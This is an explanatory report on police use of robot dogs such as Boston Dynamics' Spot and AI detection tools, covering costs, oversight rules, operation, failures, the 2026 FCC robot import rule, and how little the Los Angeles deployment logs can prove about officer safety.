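# Robot dogs and AI detection tools in policing: evidence on safety and the risks of use without oversight

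## What these tools are and what police expect from them

A robot dog is a four-legged ground robot that can climb stairs and cross debris. Police in the United States mostly buy Spot, which is made by the American company Boston Dynamics and is about the size of a German shepherd. Some police records call it a quadruped unmanned ground vehicle. An AI detection tool is software that searches images, sound or other sensor data for a target, such as a gun, a gunshot, a face or a number plate. Police mainly hope to use both to learn about a danger before an officer is next to it.

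Seattle's bomb squad introduced its new Spot robot to the public in November 2026. On an ordinary call, such as a suspicious package in an upstairs room, an operator as far as a mile away can steer the robot up the stairs, open the door with its arm and put the package in a safe container. Spot weighs less than 100 pounds and travels in a regular pickup truck, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). The squad's five other robots run on treads, as TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) noted, and some of the department's bomb robots are nearly 20 years old. Spot can balance and avoid obstacles on its own, but in police work a person usually steers it and makes the decisions.

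One example of an AI detection tool is a school corridor camera that feeds its images to software trained to find guns. The software scores each image by how much something in it resembles a gun. When the score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert to whoever is on duty. An alert is a statistical guess, and where real guns are rare, most alerts can be wrong even if the software hardly ever misses a gun. So a person normally looks at the image before anyone acts, a step known as the human check. Gunshot sensors and number-plate readers also produce alerts, from microphones and roadside cameras.

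Police usually send a robot dog to an incident they already know about, but an alert from a detection tool can start one. If a corridor camera mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, armed officers may rush to a place where nothing was happening.

### From bomb squads to robot dogs

Bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and the robots became common in the early 2000s, the roboticist Robin Murphy told Kelly (2025) in the Bloomberg article *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*. Some came from the armed forces. *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a May 2024 brief from CJTTEC, a technology-testing centre funded by the US Justice Department, traces these transfers to the defence acts of 1990 and 1991, which allowed the military to pass equipment to police. The early robots had wheels or tracks, and police used them mainly for bomb disposal and reconnaissance.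 They struggled with rough ground and stairs, which legged robots handle better.

Boston Dynamics built its first four-legged prototype, BigDog, in 2005 with money from the Pentagon's research agency, and put Spot on sale in 2019 (Pusic and Garon, 2024, *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*). The Massachusetts State Police leased one that year. Government Fleet reported that, apart from tests, they sent it to two real incidents. The state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union was already urging the police to write a policy on robots. New York's police began using Spot in 2020, stopped in 2021 after a public backlash and brought it back in 2023.

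Boston Dynamics told Kelly in November 2025 that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs and raids) in the US and Canada were using Spot. Eighteen months earlier, CJTTEC had identified only a handful of American agencies that had bought any robot dog. Some of the increase may come from the method of counting, since an outside researcher has to find buyers the manufacturer already knows about, but the company also described a surge of police interest over the previous two years.

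The total is still small. Boston Dynamics puts the number of bomb squads in the United States at 466. The 60 teams it counted would equal about 13 percent of those squads, but the true share must be lower because the 60 include SWAT teams and Canadian teams. Most of the roughly 2,000 Spots at work worldwide by late 2025 were in factories, utilities and similar places, not with police.

Federal agencies are now buying robot dogs too. In August, *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (Cox, 2026) reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to spend between one and two million dollars on Spot robots. A month later, *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) described a contract for the robots to search hazardous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border.

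Outside North America, the record consists of scattered cases, with no national totals. Kelly lists Italy's national police and the Dutch defence ministry among Spot's users. Dutch police have tested the robot for drug-lab raids in a 15-by-20-metre mock-up, where it found hazardous substances and moved them into a container, according to Lidar News' *Robotic Dog Spot Enhances Safety in Drug Raids* (2024). In Germany, the police of North Rhine-Westphalia have hosted demonstrations at their innovation lab, according to the trade association Bitkom (2026). Chinese state media show robot dogs in a more public role. Xinhua's *Police dog meets its robot teammates* (2026) shows one patrolling the city of Pu'er with a live police dog and a humanoid robot. In *GT on the spot*, Zhao (2026) watched another at a police technology fair, where exhibitors said it could detect toxic gas. Both reports are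 closer to publicity than to evidence of regular use.

In America, too, buying a robot doesn't prove that police use it regularly. Honolulu's police bought a Spot for $150,000 during the Covid-19 pandemic and used it more than 100 times in 2021, for temperature checks, interviews and remote medical appointments at a camp for homeless people. Civil Beat (2025) found that they had not used it since and were still working out what else it might do. The robot would appear in a count of adoptions, but a count of deployments, meaning uses at real incidents as logged by the department, would show that it is idle.

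### What they cost

A Spot without add-ons starts at between $75,000 and $100,000, but police rarely buy one that way. St. Petersburg, Florida, paid $226,000 for a Spot with an arm to open doors, a 360-degree camera paired with an infrared one, and a radio system to extend the robot's range. Other departments have paid more.

| Buyer | Price per robot | Who paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | $150,000 | Federal pandemic relief | Civil Beat |
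| St. Petersburg | $226,000 | A private family foundation | CJTTEC |
| Massachusetts State Police | about $250,000 | Mainly state grants | Kelly |
| Los Angeles | $278,000 | A police charity | Pusic and Garon |
| Seattle | $360,000 | A federal emergency-management grant | TechSpot |

The third column may matter as much as the second. A department that receives a robot as a gift or through a grant never has to weigh it against two more officers or a new van, a comparison that would force it to spell out the benefit it expects. In Wichita, Kansas, cost did become an issue. After weeks of debate, the city council voted four to three to approve one robot for $340,000 and required the police to report on its use and effectiveness, according to *Kan. City OKs $340K Robot Dog for Police After Narrow Council Vote*.

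Spending on detection tools is harder to isolate. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* cites a consultancy's forecast that the market for AI in law enforcement will grow from about $3.5 billion in 2024 to more than $6.6 billion by 2033. That category could include software that drafts police reports, so the forecast is a poor guide to spending on gun detectors or plate readers alone.

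### Five promised gains

Police and vendors tend to group several benefits under the word "safety". It helps to assess each one separately, because a tool could deliver one and fail at another. Each claimed benefit is a difference between what happened with the tool and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a fair test needs a comparison, such as similar incidents at a department without a robot or similar streets without sensors. Before-and-after figures from a single place are a poor comparison because police often buy equipment after a bad year, and bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones regardless of what police buy.

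ICE gave "officer safety" as a reason for its purchase, and Boston Dynamics tells customers on its *Government & Public Safety* page that their operators can stay safe while they investigate from a distance. This is plausible, since an officer doesn't have to enter a room if a robot goes in instead. Evidence for it would be a lower injury rate at standoffs and bomb calls with a robot than at comparable ones without. This is hard to establish, partly because officers without the new robot might have waited or sent the tracked robot they already owned, and partly because injuries at such incidents are rare. For example, a hypothetical department that handles ten standoffs a year, with a 2 percent chance of an officer being hurt at each, would have more than a one-in-three chance of going five years without an injury, even without a robot.

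**Less force used on suspects.** When Taylor, Michigan, leased a robot dog, the city's police chief, John Blair, said it could "prevent officers from having to use serious force, including deadly force", Police1 reported. An officer who is out of danger has more time and less reason to shoot. In *Regulating Police Robots*, the legal scholars Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari take that argument seriously but say armed robots could also lead police to use more force, because an operator may find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen and people deciding as a group may each feel less responsible. Only a comparison of how often police use force at similar incidents with and without robots, including force applied through the robot, can settle the question.

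The promise of deterring crime applies mainly to patrol robots and to cameras and sensors that watch an area all day. Knightscope, which makes a wheeled patrol robot, credited its machine with a 46 percent fall in crime reports in Huntington Park, California. Isaacs and colleagues advise treating the figure with great caution because vendors' claims often aren't independently checked. The city's police chief also conceded that there were few examples of arrests made because of the robot. A proper test would compare the area with similar areas without the robot over the same months. It would also check whether crime had moved to surrounding streets and whether residents had stopped reporting it.

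Police also expect these tools to speed up emergency response. Some measurements exist, but they are for flying drones. Police in Chula Vista, California, send drones to emergency calls, and according to their records a drone reaches a life-threatening call in an average of 3.9 minutes, compared with 6.3 minutes for officers on the ground. But a drone can't give first aid or make an arrest, so what matters to a victim is how soon a person arrives. Robot dogs are unlikely to speed up response because they take time to set up, and CJTTEC cautions that they may not suit urgent calls. Detection tools are more promising, since an alert can reach police before anyone has called. Short-staffed departments have a clear reason to want faster response. In a survey cited by Axios, around 75 percent of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies. To show that detection tools speed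 up response, a study would have to find that help arrived sooner than at similar incidents without an alert, and ideally that the earlier arrival improved the outcome, for example by saving a life.

**Fewer needless encounters.** Chula Vista's drone operators closed nearly a quarter of their calls without sending an officer. In one case, a caller reported a man waving a gun, but the operator saw he was holding a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. A detection tool might also prevent needless encounters, or it might cause more of them, because each false alarm (an alert with no real target behind it) can send officers to someone who has done nothing wrong. The useful comparison is between the total number of stops with and without the tool, including those that turned up nothing.

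### Transparency and human oversight

These comparisons are possible only if someone outside the department can access the records. Transparency here means that the public can learn which tools a police force uses, where it uses them and with what results. Human oversight means that a named person can check a use of the tool, stop it and answer for it afterwards.

Human control of these tools and public accountability for their use do not always go together. An officer may watch a robot's entire video feed while the public learns nothing about the operation. A department with an excellent published policy may still have a reviewer who approves every alert without checking it. Human control also does not amount to oversight if nobody later asks the operator to account for what happened.

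Manufacturers set some limits themselves. Boston Dynamics requires police customers to explain how they will use Spot before it ships one, and its contracts forbid arming the robot and let the company shut it down remotely if a buyer does so. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Kelly that "you can't really rely on the goodwill of a particular company." She wants public disclosure and a role for city councils and elected oversight bodies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is more favorable to the robots but wants the situations in which they may be used put in writing in advance.

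Cities have made some progress on overseeing police robot dogs, but it has been uneven. Los Angeles requires its police to report every quarter on how they used their robot dog, the results and any problems. Seattle's council approved the city's purchase only after a privacy and security review, so residents could learn about the robot before the police bought it. By mid-November 2026, the police were already planning to buy a second robot but had not disclosed how many times they had used the first.

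## How a police robot dog is operated and where it fails

Police mostly use robot dogs to put a camera, a loudspeaker and a gripping arm in places where officers don't want to stand. The New York Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) is one of the more detailed published accounts of how they do this. It is an impact and use policy, which describes a surveillance tool and the rules for using it, and city law requires the department to publish it. The policy covers the department's Spot robot dogs, which New York's police call Digidogs, and two tracked robots, PackBot and Avatar.

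### From the request to the decision

In New York, officers who want a robot, for example outside a barricaded apartment, must ask one of two specialist units, where a supervisor decides whether a robot suits the situation. Under an earlier policy, NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), only the Chief of Department, the top uniformed officer, could authorize Digidog. The NYPD doesn't seek a court order because it says it uses these robots only in emergencies.

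In Los Angeles, the incident commander at the scene and the head of the counter-terrorism and special operations bureau, or someone acting for the bureau head, must both approve a deployment. According to LAPD's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025), a deputy chief or a commander gave the second approval for each of the four deployments in the year to June 2025. Requiring a second approval may take longer, but it gives investigators two people to question if something goes wrong.

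The operator then steers the robot with a rugged tablet and joysticks while watching live video. Other officers can follow the video on a larger screen nearby. New York requires the operator to stay at the scene and keep continuous control. In Pullman, Washington, the officers who fly the department's drones also drive its robot dog, according to Police Magazine's *K-9s Go High Tech* (2024).

The information a robot dog sends back depends on its equipment. Boston Dynamics offers a camera that covers every direction and magnifies up to 25 times, a thermal camera that detects heat through smoke, and a speaker and microphones for talking with someone inside. The arm has its own camera and can lift up to 15 pounds and drag up to 50. Police can add gas or radiation sensors. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*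 (2024) found that when New York's police replaced their leased Digidog with two newer ones in 2023, they also gained the ability to map a room in three dimensions and sample the chemistry of the air.

Someone still has to interpret the robot's sensor data. A thermal camera shows a warm patch, which might be a person or a heater. In one Los Angeles search, the camera picked up a "possible thermal signature" under a heap of belongings, and police learned where the suspect was only when he came out.

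A commander decides how to act on the robot's video. Boston Dynamics gives a 2022 example from St. Petersburg, Florida, where a man was holding his three-year-old son in a pickup truck with blankets over the windows. The operator used the camera on the robot's arm to look inside. Medics watching the video feared that the boy was unresponsive, and commanders ordered the SWAT team to end the standoff. The officers could see that the man had scissors and which door he was facing, and they moved in when he dropped the scissors. This is a manufacturer's success story, but it shows how the operator, medics and commanders divide the work.

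### What happens to the recordings

New York and Los Angeles handle the video differently. The NYPD says it doesn't record or keep video, sound or sensor data from these robots, although they may be capable of recording. It logs the date, time, place, purpose, operator and authorizing officer. If the NYPD keeps no video, a public records request for it would return nothing.

In Los Angeles, the robot dog's audio, video and mapping data go to Evidence.com, an online evidence store that police and prosecutors can use, according to *Robot Dog QUGV*, a page on Architecture of Surveillance, a site critical of the department. But recording can depend on the operator. During a February 2025 deployment, the operator didn't record, and the footage that reached Evidence.com came from his body camera. A body camera films what is in front of the officer, which may not include the tablet's screen.

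New York's rule can protect privacy. Police may send a robot into the home of someone who has done nothing wrong, as they did with a neighbor's apartment in Los Angeles, and that person may not want them to keep a detailed map of the bedroom. But the rule also leaves a defense lawyer or an inspector unable to check what the operator saw. Keeping the footage for a short, fixed period would partly address both concerns. New York's police kept video from a wheeled patrol robot for 30 days.

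### What legs add and what they cost

Tracked robots can climb stairs too, although stair climbing is the usual argument for legs. By the NYPD's own figures, the tracked PackBot climbs stairs, weighs 58 pounds to Digidog's 70, and moves at up to 5.8 miles an hour to Digidog's 3.5. Legs are more useful on cluttered ground. Los Angeles police chose their robot dog for an overgrown yard, a debris-filled apartment and a floor strewn with clothes that would have caught in a tracked robot's treads.

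These were mostly predictions, since officers didn't send in a tracked robot first to see whether it got stuck. ABC7's *A look at the new high tech policing tools LAPD is using* describes the exception. Assistant Chief Dominic Choi told the city's police commissioners that an older wheeled robot had failed to retrieve two weapons near a wounded suspect, and that the robot dog then fetched them one at a time. This is only one case, but it compares the two machines on the same task.

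Drones, the other alternative, are faster, but branches and tight interiors can stop them, and their batteries run down sooner. John Ragosa, who operates Spot for the Massachusetts State Police, told Kelly that in his experience the robot lasts about an hour and a half, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone. Standoffs can last much longer. In 2024 Ragosa's force used Spot in a seven-hour standoff. Running the robot throughout would have taken at least five batteries, and someone would have had to bring it back for each change. A charge lasts longer when the robot stays still and runs out sooner when it carries heavy equipment or crosses rough ground.

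The time police need to get a robot dog working is less clear. Shaun Ray, who manages Spot's government sales, says Spot takes three minutes to get into place at a suspicious package, while a tracked or wheeled robot takes 30 minutes to an hour. But he gives no timings from real calls, and CJTTEC warns that robot dogs may not suit urgent calls.

Robin Murphy doubts that every police department should own a robot dog, and asks whether the extra mobility justifies the cost and complexity. A legged robot is more complex partly because it has to balance. If it loses power it can fall over, while a tracked robot usually just stops. Spot's operators can press a "self-right" button on the tablet, but this is of little use if the robot is wedged between a bed and a wall.

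### Degrees of autonomy

Isaacs and colleagues describe robot autonomy as a spectrum. Remote control is at one end, with a person making every decision. When New York's police use a robot's arm, for example, the operator directs each movement using live video. Most bomb-disposal robots work this way too.

With assisted steering, the operator chooses where to go, but the robot may handle some of the details, such as stopping before it hits a wall or working out how to close its gripper around an object. Spot always uses some of this assistance, because nobody could place each of its four feet on a staircase by joystick. So when a police department describes a robot dog as manually operated, it means that a person controls the route and the task while software controls the legs.

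Under supervised autonomy, a person gives the robot a destination or a route, watches its progress and can take over. Spot can use its Autowalk feature to repeat a route an operator has already taught it. Boston Dynamics advertised the model the NYPD uses for its newer Digidogs as having unlimited Autowalk, so the department's rules, more than the hardware, keep them under manual control.

The most autonomous use of police robots is unattended patrol. Knightscope built its wheeled K5 for this, and New York's police tested one at the Times Square subway station in a pilot that ended in 2024. The K5 followed pre-programmed routes and used light, sound, video and GPS sensors to avoid obstacles.

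How a department defines autonomy can affect which robots its rules cover. A version of the Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26* with a blank effective date has a footnote that limits the policy to robots that humans directly control and excludes "autonomous or partially autonomous robots." On a strict reading, a robot dog that avoids obstacles by itself is partially autonomous, so the policy might not cover it.

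Tactical teams have good reasons to keep their robots mostly under remote control. They send them into unmapped places where furniture may block the door and a person may be hiding, armed or hurt. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media in *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside their training data. The circumstances in a barricaded apartment are far from narrow. Autonomy would also save little labor, because a whole team is already at the scene and the robot goes out only a few times a year.

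Patrol robot companies have the opposite incentives. Their robots cover the same ground every night, and customers buy them to avoid paying a guard, who earns about $40,000 a year on average in the United States. Knightscope offered San Antonio's airport a robot for $21,000 a year, but it would have cost more than a guard if it had needed its own operator on every shift.

### What goes wrong

Most of the reported failures have ordinary causes. Concrete and steel can weaken the radio link. The NYPD's newer robots can switch to other ways of sending data where radio fails, but its policy doesn't specify which. The department lists lost signal as a cause of falls, along with stairs, slopes, slippery floors, cords and brightly colored obstacles. It also lists restricted camera angles, poor lighting and snagging on debris as common problems with ground robots in general.

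Sometimes a small part fails and the robot is no longer useful. In a September 2024 search in Los Angeles, the camera on the gripper malfunctioned after the robot had opened one door, so it couldn't open the next. Officers finished the search with a police dog. Suspects can also damage the robot. During the seven-hour standoff in Massachusetts, the man inside shot at Spot and partly disabled it. This arguably counts in the robot's favor, since nobody was standing where the bullets went, but the police also lost some of their view during a gunfight.

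The best-known collisions involve wheeled patrol robots. In 2016 a Knightscope robot at a Silicon Valley shopping center rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company apologized and said the robot had veered to avoid him and he had run backwards into it. The following year another fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C. San Antonio's airport decided in 2024 not to lease one after a one-month test in which the robot struggled to navigate and respond to door alarms. A tactical robot dog probably poses less risk to the public because it meets fewer bystanders and has a trained operator.

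There is little data on how often police robot dogs cause accidents. New York's police and fire departments had used Digidog only five times by May 2024, including one use by the fire department, and five uses are too few to reveal a rare accident. The NYPD's 2023 policy reported no known health or safety issues with its cameras and robots. The 2026 policy includes warnings about collisions, falls and moving joints that can trap fingers even when the robot is off, and it states that misuse could cause severe injury or death. The city's inspector general had earlier criticized the department for leaving Digidog's safety risks out of its public policy.

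### Security flaws and the 2026 import ban

A robot dog is also a networked computer with cameras, and researchers have reported security flaws in some low-cost models. A security flaw might let an outsider watch the video, copy stored data or take over the controls. Access to the video may be the most serious risk for police, because it could show an armed suspect where officers are standing. The NYPD says it encrypts the link to its robots, requires a login and runs the control software on a closed network. These are sensible defenses, but the department's policy doesn't mention any outside test of them.

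The US government acted on this worry in 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, keeps a "Covered List" of products that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On July 28 the FCC (2026) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" except those that the Department of War specifically approves. The agencies had warned that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to watch Americans. The passages the FCC quotes don't name a model or describe an actual hack.

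Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and the ban works by denying it to products on the FCC's Covered List. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, defines the type of robot covered as a mobile ground robot of more than 4.4 pounds that works at a distance from its operator and has sensors, a network connection and control software. The definition explicitly includes four-legged robots.

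Wherever its maker is headquartered, a robot counts as foreign-produced unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under federal purchasing rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. To qualify, it must be made in the United States, and through 2028 American parts must make up more than 65 percent of its component cost. A robot from an American company could fail this test if it relies heavily on imported motors or sensors.

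The name "import ban" is slightly misleading, however, because the rule applies only to new models. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the FCC (2026) explained that shops can keep importing and selling models it has already authorized and that owners can keep using what they have. Federal government purchases are exempt, so an agency such as ICE can still buy a new foreign model that the government considers too risky to be sold to a city police department.

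This affects Pullman's police, for example, whose robot dog, MIKE, comes from the Chinese company Unitree. MIKE streams video, maps rooms with a laser scanner, carries up to 25 pounds and lets a negotiator speak to a suspect through one-way audio. Under the new rule, Pullman can keep MIKE and buy another of the same model if the FCC had already authorized it, but it needs the Department of War's approval to move to a new Unitree model.

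Repairs and updates will matter more over time. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lets manufacturers keep sending software updates, including security fixes, until at least January 1, 2029 to robots that are already authorized. Manufacturers need a separate waiver to change an existing model's hardware, according to the legal alert *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, although the FCC has routinely granted such waivers for internet routers.

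The ban therefore does little about the robots that police already own. Any flaws in them remain until the manufacturer sends a fix, and departments have to trust it to do so. If the FCC lets the software waiver lapse in 2029, departments could be left with working robots that no longer get security fixes.

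## Robot dogs at standoffs: the evidence on officer safety

A robot dog can protect officers at a standoff by going where they would otherwise have to go themselves. Aaron Breshears, a police commander in Pullman, Washington, told Police Magazine that negotiators often can't talk to a barricaded suspect until someone brings him a phone, which can mean sending a SWAT team up to the building. A robot can carry the phone instead. New York's police used Spot similarly during its first trial there, when it took food to five hostages in Queens, according to Government Technology's *The Early Chronicles of Spot, the Robot Police Dog* (2021).

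Breshears also said that commanders may refuse to let an officer deliver the phone because it is too dangerous. No officer would have gone in that case, so the robot doesn't keep anyone out of danger, but it does allow a conversation the negotiators would otherwise have missed, which may be worth just as much. Published accounts of standoffs rarely include what officers would have done without the robot.

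### The Los Angeles log

Los Angeles has one of the more detailed public records, because the city council made regular reports a condition of accepting the robot. LAPD logged four deployments between July 2024 and June 2025.

| Date and place | Situation | What the robot dog did | What officers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2024, North Hollywood | Search for further suspects after a police shooting | Checked the yard and several rooms and opened one door, but couldn't open the next because its gripper camera failed | Finished the search with a police dog and found nobody |
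| December 21, 2024, Hollywood | Man wanted for an assault with a sword, who had possibly climbed into a neighbor's apartment | Searched the neighbor's apartment and detected possible body heat under a pile in a closet | Arrested the man when he came out during the search |
| February 11, 2025, Harbor area | Armed man, possibly inside a shed | Searched around the shed, then showed its operator that the man had come out with a pistol | Talked with the man before he came out, and arrested him after he fled |
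| March 27, 2025, South Figueroa Street | Man who had reportedly pointed a rifle at pedestrians and then barricaded himself in an apartment | Checked the route through the building after his arrest | Completed the search |

In two of the four incidents, the robot had no suspect to find. The North Hollywood property was empty, but officers couldn't have known that, and searching an unfamiliar building after a shooting is a reasonable job for a robot. On South Figueroa Street, the most dangerous part was over before the robot went in. SWAT officers had seen the man at a window with a firearm, a police shooting had followed, and he was already in custody.

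The February deployment is probably the strongest evidence for the robot. Its operator saw the pistol on a screen and kept the man in view without following him on foot. But the man still ran, and the log doesn't show how close other officers were when he came out. In December the robot also searched a home where an armed man might have been hiding, but it isn't clear whether he gave up because of the search.

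None of the four entries records whether an officer was hurt. SWAT operates the robot and also carried out the yearly evaluation, which the police chief signed and the civilian Police Commission approved. The department concluded that all four deployments had followed its procedures. It described its system for tracking approvals and deployments as "effective" but made no such finding about the robot.

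The LAPD used the robot about as often in its first year. KNX News' *When is the LAPD robot dog deployed?* counted four uses, the last in a two-story house in Van Nuys where police were looking for burglars. The robot found a shotgun but no suspects. In total, the LAPD used it at least eight times over roughly two years.

### Koreatown, a Hollywood bus and Hyannis

In its first deployment, in August 2023, the Los Angeles robot fetched two guns that a wheeled robot had failed to retrieve. The guns were lying near a wounded man at a Koreatown strip mall, and officers approached him only once they were gone, according to the assistant chief's account in ABC7. NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD reports 2 more uses of its robotic dog* instead describes the robot dragging away a single rifle in the Mid-City area while officers negotiated with the man.

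In both accounts, officers arrested a man who no longer had a gun beside him, which is surely safer than arresting him with one. But the accounts don't show whether officers would otherwise have arrested him while the gun was still there. They might have kept talking, or waited until he was too weak to resist. The danger the robot removed also depends on how badly he was hurt and whether he could have reached the guns, and neither account makes this clear.

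Three months later, police used the robot in a standoff on a city bus in Hollywood. A passenger had seen a gun in a bag under a man's seat, and the driver let everyone else off. The police credited the robot with helping to end the incident without putting anyone in harm's way. It later emerged that the man had slept through the three hours police spent outside, and an LAPD spokesperson confirmed to L.A. TACO that the weapon was a BB gun (*LAPD SWAT Deploys Robot Police Dog During Standoff With Man Sleeping*, 2023).

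The robot's role is still unclear. Streetsblog Los Angeles asked the LAPD what the robot had done and why it had taken three hours to send it in, but the department declined to answer (*LAPD Admits Man Who Slept Thru 3-Hour Bus "Standoff" Was Carrying BB*, 2023). In a later report to the commissioners, the police wrote that they had used the robot to "create a barrier between the suspect and the firearm." KNX News reported that the robot went in to remove the gun.

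It would be unfair to judge the decision by the fact that the weapon was a BB gun, because officers had good reason to think it was real. The robot may even have protected the sleeping man more than it protected them. Someone who wakes up surrounded by armed officers and reaches for his bag is in serious danger, and putting a machine between him and the bag might reduce that danger. The first headlines focused on the robot, but the public record doesn't show whether it protected him in this way.

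In a 2024 standoff in Hyannis, Massachusetts, a man shot at the state police's Spot robot dog. Police had gone there after reports that he was holding his mother at knifepoint, and he exchanged gunfire with officers from inside the house. According to Boston Dynamics, nobody had shot at a Spot on the job before.

Officers might not have faced all of the shots fired at Spot if the robot hadn't been there. Police might have stayed behind armored vehicles. The man may also have found it easier to shoot at a machine than at a person, or fired because the machine came close. Police Magazine's account rests on the manufacturer and a state police spokesman, Tim McGuirk, who said that Spot helps first responders achieve "a peaceful outcome without injury". "Peaceful" doesn't accurately describe a gunfight, even if no officer was hurt.

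### Most standoffs end quietly anyway

Police departments tend to publicize robot deployments that went well, but judging whether a robot helped requires knowing how often standoffs ended peacefully without one. The Los Angeles Times article *No culture of violence in SWAT, LAPD review finds* (2022) reports that the city's SWAT officers used no force in 1,245 of the 1,350 incidents they went to between 2012 and 2022 (92 percent). The department didn't get its robot dog until 2023.

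If each incident has a 92 percent chance of ending without force, all four of four incidents will end that way about 72 percent of the time. A department that used a robot at four incidents in its first year would therefore have a good chance of seeing no force used, even if the robot had no effect.

Staff from the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General watched eight police barricades in person in 2025. Their *Review of the Los Angeles Police Department Special Weapons and Tactics Operations* (2026) describes two that ended without any mention of a robot dog. In April, a woman who had threatened maintenance workers with two knives shut herself in her apartment. Negotiators spoke to her through a loudspeaker on an armored vehicle, and she came out after several minutes. In June, a man who had shot his neighbor fired three rounds at SWAT officers, who had taken cover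 behind a large shield. They didn't shoot back, but fired six small canisters of chemical agent into his home, and he then surrendered. If police had used a robot dog in the April case, it might well have been credited with the outcome.

A similar explanation may apply to a Los Angeles deployment in October 2023. The robot stood in a hallway and sent back live video while officers negotiated with a man who had fired into his upstairs neighbors' floor. The police reported that the video let them keep a safe distance. But they arrested him after putting chemical agents into the apartment, a tactic they also used without the robot in June 2025.

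Comparing the robot's incidents with all other SWAT incidents wouldn't fully solve the problem, because commanders choose where to send it. The robot will look worse than it is if they save it for the most dangerous standoffs, and better than it is if they mostly send it once a scene is contained and there is time to set up. The Los Angeles log includes both kinds of incident, one with a man who was armed and moving about and another with a man already under arrest.

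### How little four uses can prove

Even if no officer was hurt in any of the four logged deployments, four is too few to support much of a conclusion about whether standoffs with a robot dog are safe.

If the chance of an officer being hurt is *p* in each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of getting through *n* uses with no injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a 95 percent confidence limit excludes any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that survives is

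*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For four uses this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53, so four uses without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate of up to 53 percent per use. Nobody thinks the rate is close to that high, but the log alone is not enough to distinguish a very safe practice from one that injures an officer in every second use. Including all eight known uses would lower the limit only to 31 percent.

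The department's ten-year review included three cases in which SWAT officers were injured during an operation. If those were the only injury cases among the 1,350 incidents, which isn't certain, officers were injured in about one in 450, or 0.22 percent. Showing that operations with the robot are at least that safe would require about 1,350 consecutive uses without an injury. At four uses a year, that would take Los Angeles more than 330 years.

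Showing that a robot makes standoffs *safer* is harder still. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that injury rate, a study would need roughly 21,000 standoffs with a robot dog and as many without. If each of the 60 or so North American teams that use Spot sent it out four times a year, they would need almost 90 years to supply the first group. (This assumes the Los Angeles rate is typical. If the standoffs that get a robot are ten times as dangerous, the numbers fall by about a factor of ten, which is still a lot of standoffs.)

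There appears to be no controlled study of police ground robots, and no quasi-experimental study, which would compare similar groups with and without the robots but not assign them at random. The US Justice Department has published a technology brief on robot dogs. The summary by its Office of Justice Programs lists benefits, drawbacks and case studies from Florida, Los Angeles and Western Australia, but doesn't mention any evaluation of outcomes.

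A useful study might still be possible if it measured something more common than injuries. For example, it could record how often officers entered a building, how long after arriving they did so, and whether they used chemical agents. Los Angeles already collects much of this. After every SWAT deployment, officers fill in a report covering entries, injuries to each person involved, special equipment used and the timing of about 30 kinds of event. The inspector general's staff checked 15 of these reports and found one inconsistency. An analyst could compare each standoff where the robot dog was used with several similar ones where it wasn't. Eight uses would be too few for firm conclusions, but a dozen departments pooling their records could learn something in a few years.

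### What each use costs

The Los Angeles robot cost $277,917, according to KFI AM 640's *City Council Votes to Accept Donation of LAPD Robot Dog* (2023). If it lasts five years and is deployed four times a year, each use costs about $13,900, not including staff, training, repairs and batteries. Counting only the two deployments in 2024–25 in which a suspect was still at large raises the figure to about $27,800.

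At a rate of one injury case per 450 incidents, the city would pay about $6.3 million in hardware for each injury case avoided, even if the robot prevented every one. The figure would fall to around $630,000 if the robot's standoffs were ten times as risky as the average. These figures leave out the value of any suspects' lives saved. Preventing officer injuries is therefore not enough to justify the robot unless police send it to much more dangerous incidents than the average SWAT call.

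Police also rarely have to choose between a robot dog and an unprotected officer. The Los Angeles police used other unarmed machines, both drones and ground robots, 39 times in 2022, according to ABC7's *LAPD 'robot dog'*. The San Francisco Police Department owns 17 remote-controlled ground robots, but in 2025 it used only the small ones called Throwbots, seven times in all. Even the hardest jobs don't always require a robot with legs. Isaacs and colleagues note that in 2016, three years before Spot went on sale, the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker, and Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives.

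The benefit to measure is usually how much better a robot dog does than the next-best machine. That difference was large in Koreatown, because the other robot had already failed, but it is unknown in most of the other cases.

### Where officers get hurt

Most of the danger to police officers arises outside standoffs. In the FBI's annual figures, disturbance calls, such as family fights and bar brawls, have long been the most common setting for assaults on officers. Officers usually arrive at these calls within minutes, often in pairs, and much of the violence happens at arm's length. A robot dog that needs a specialist operator and a senior officer's approval will almost never be at these calls.

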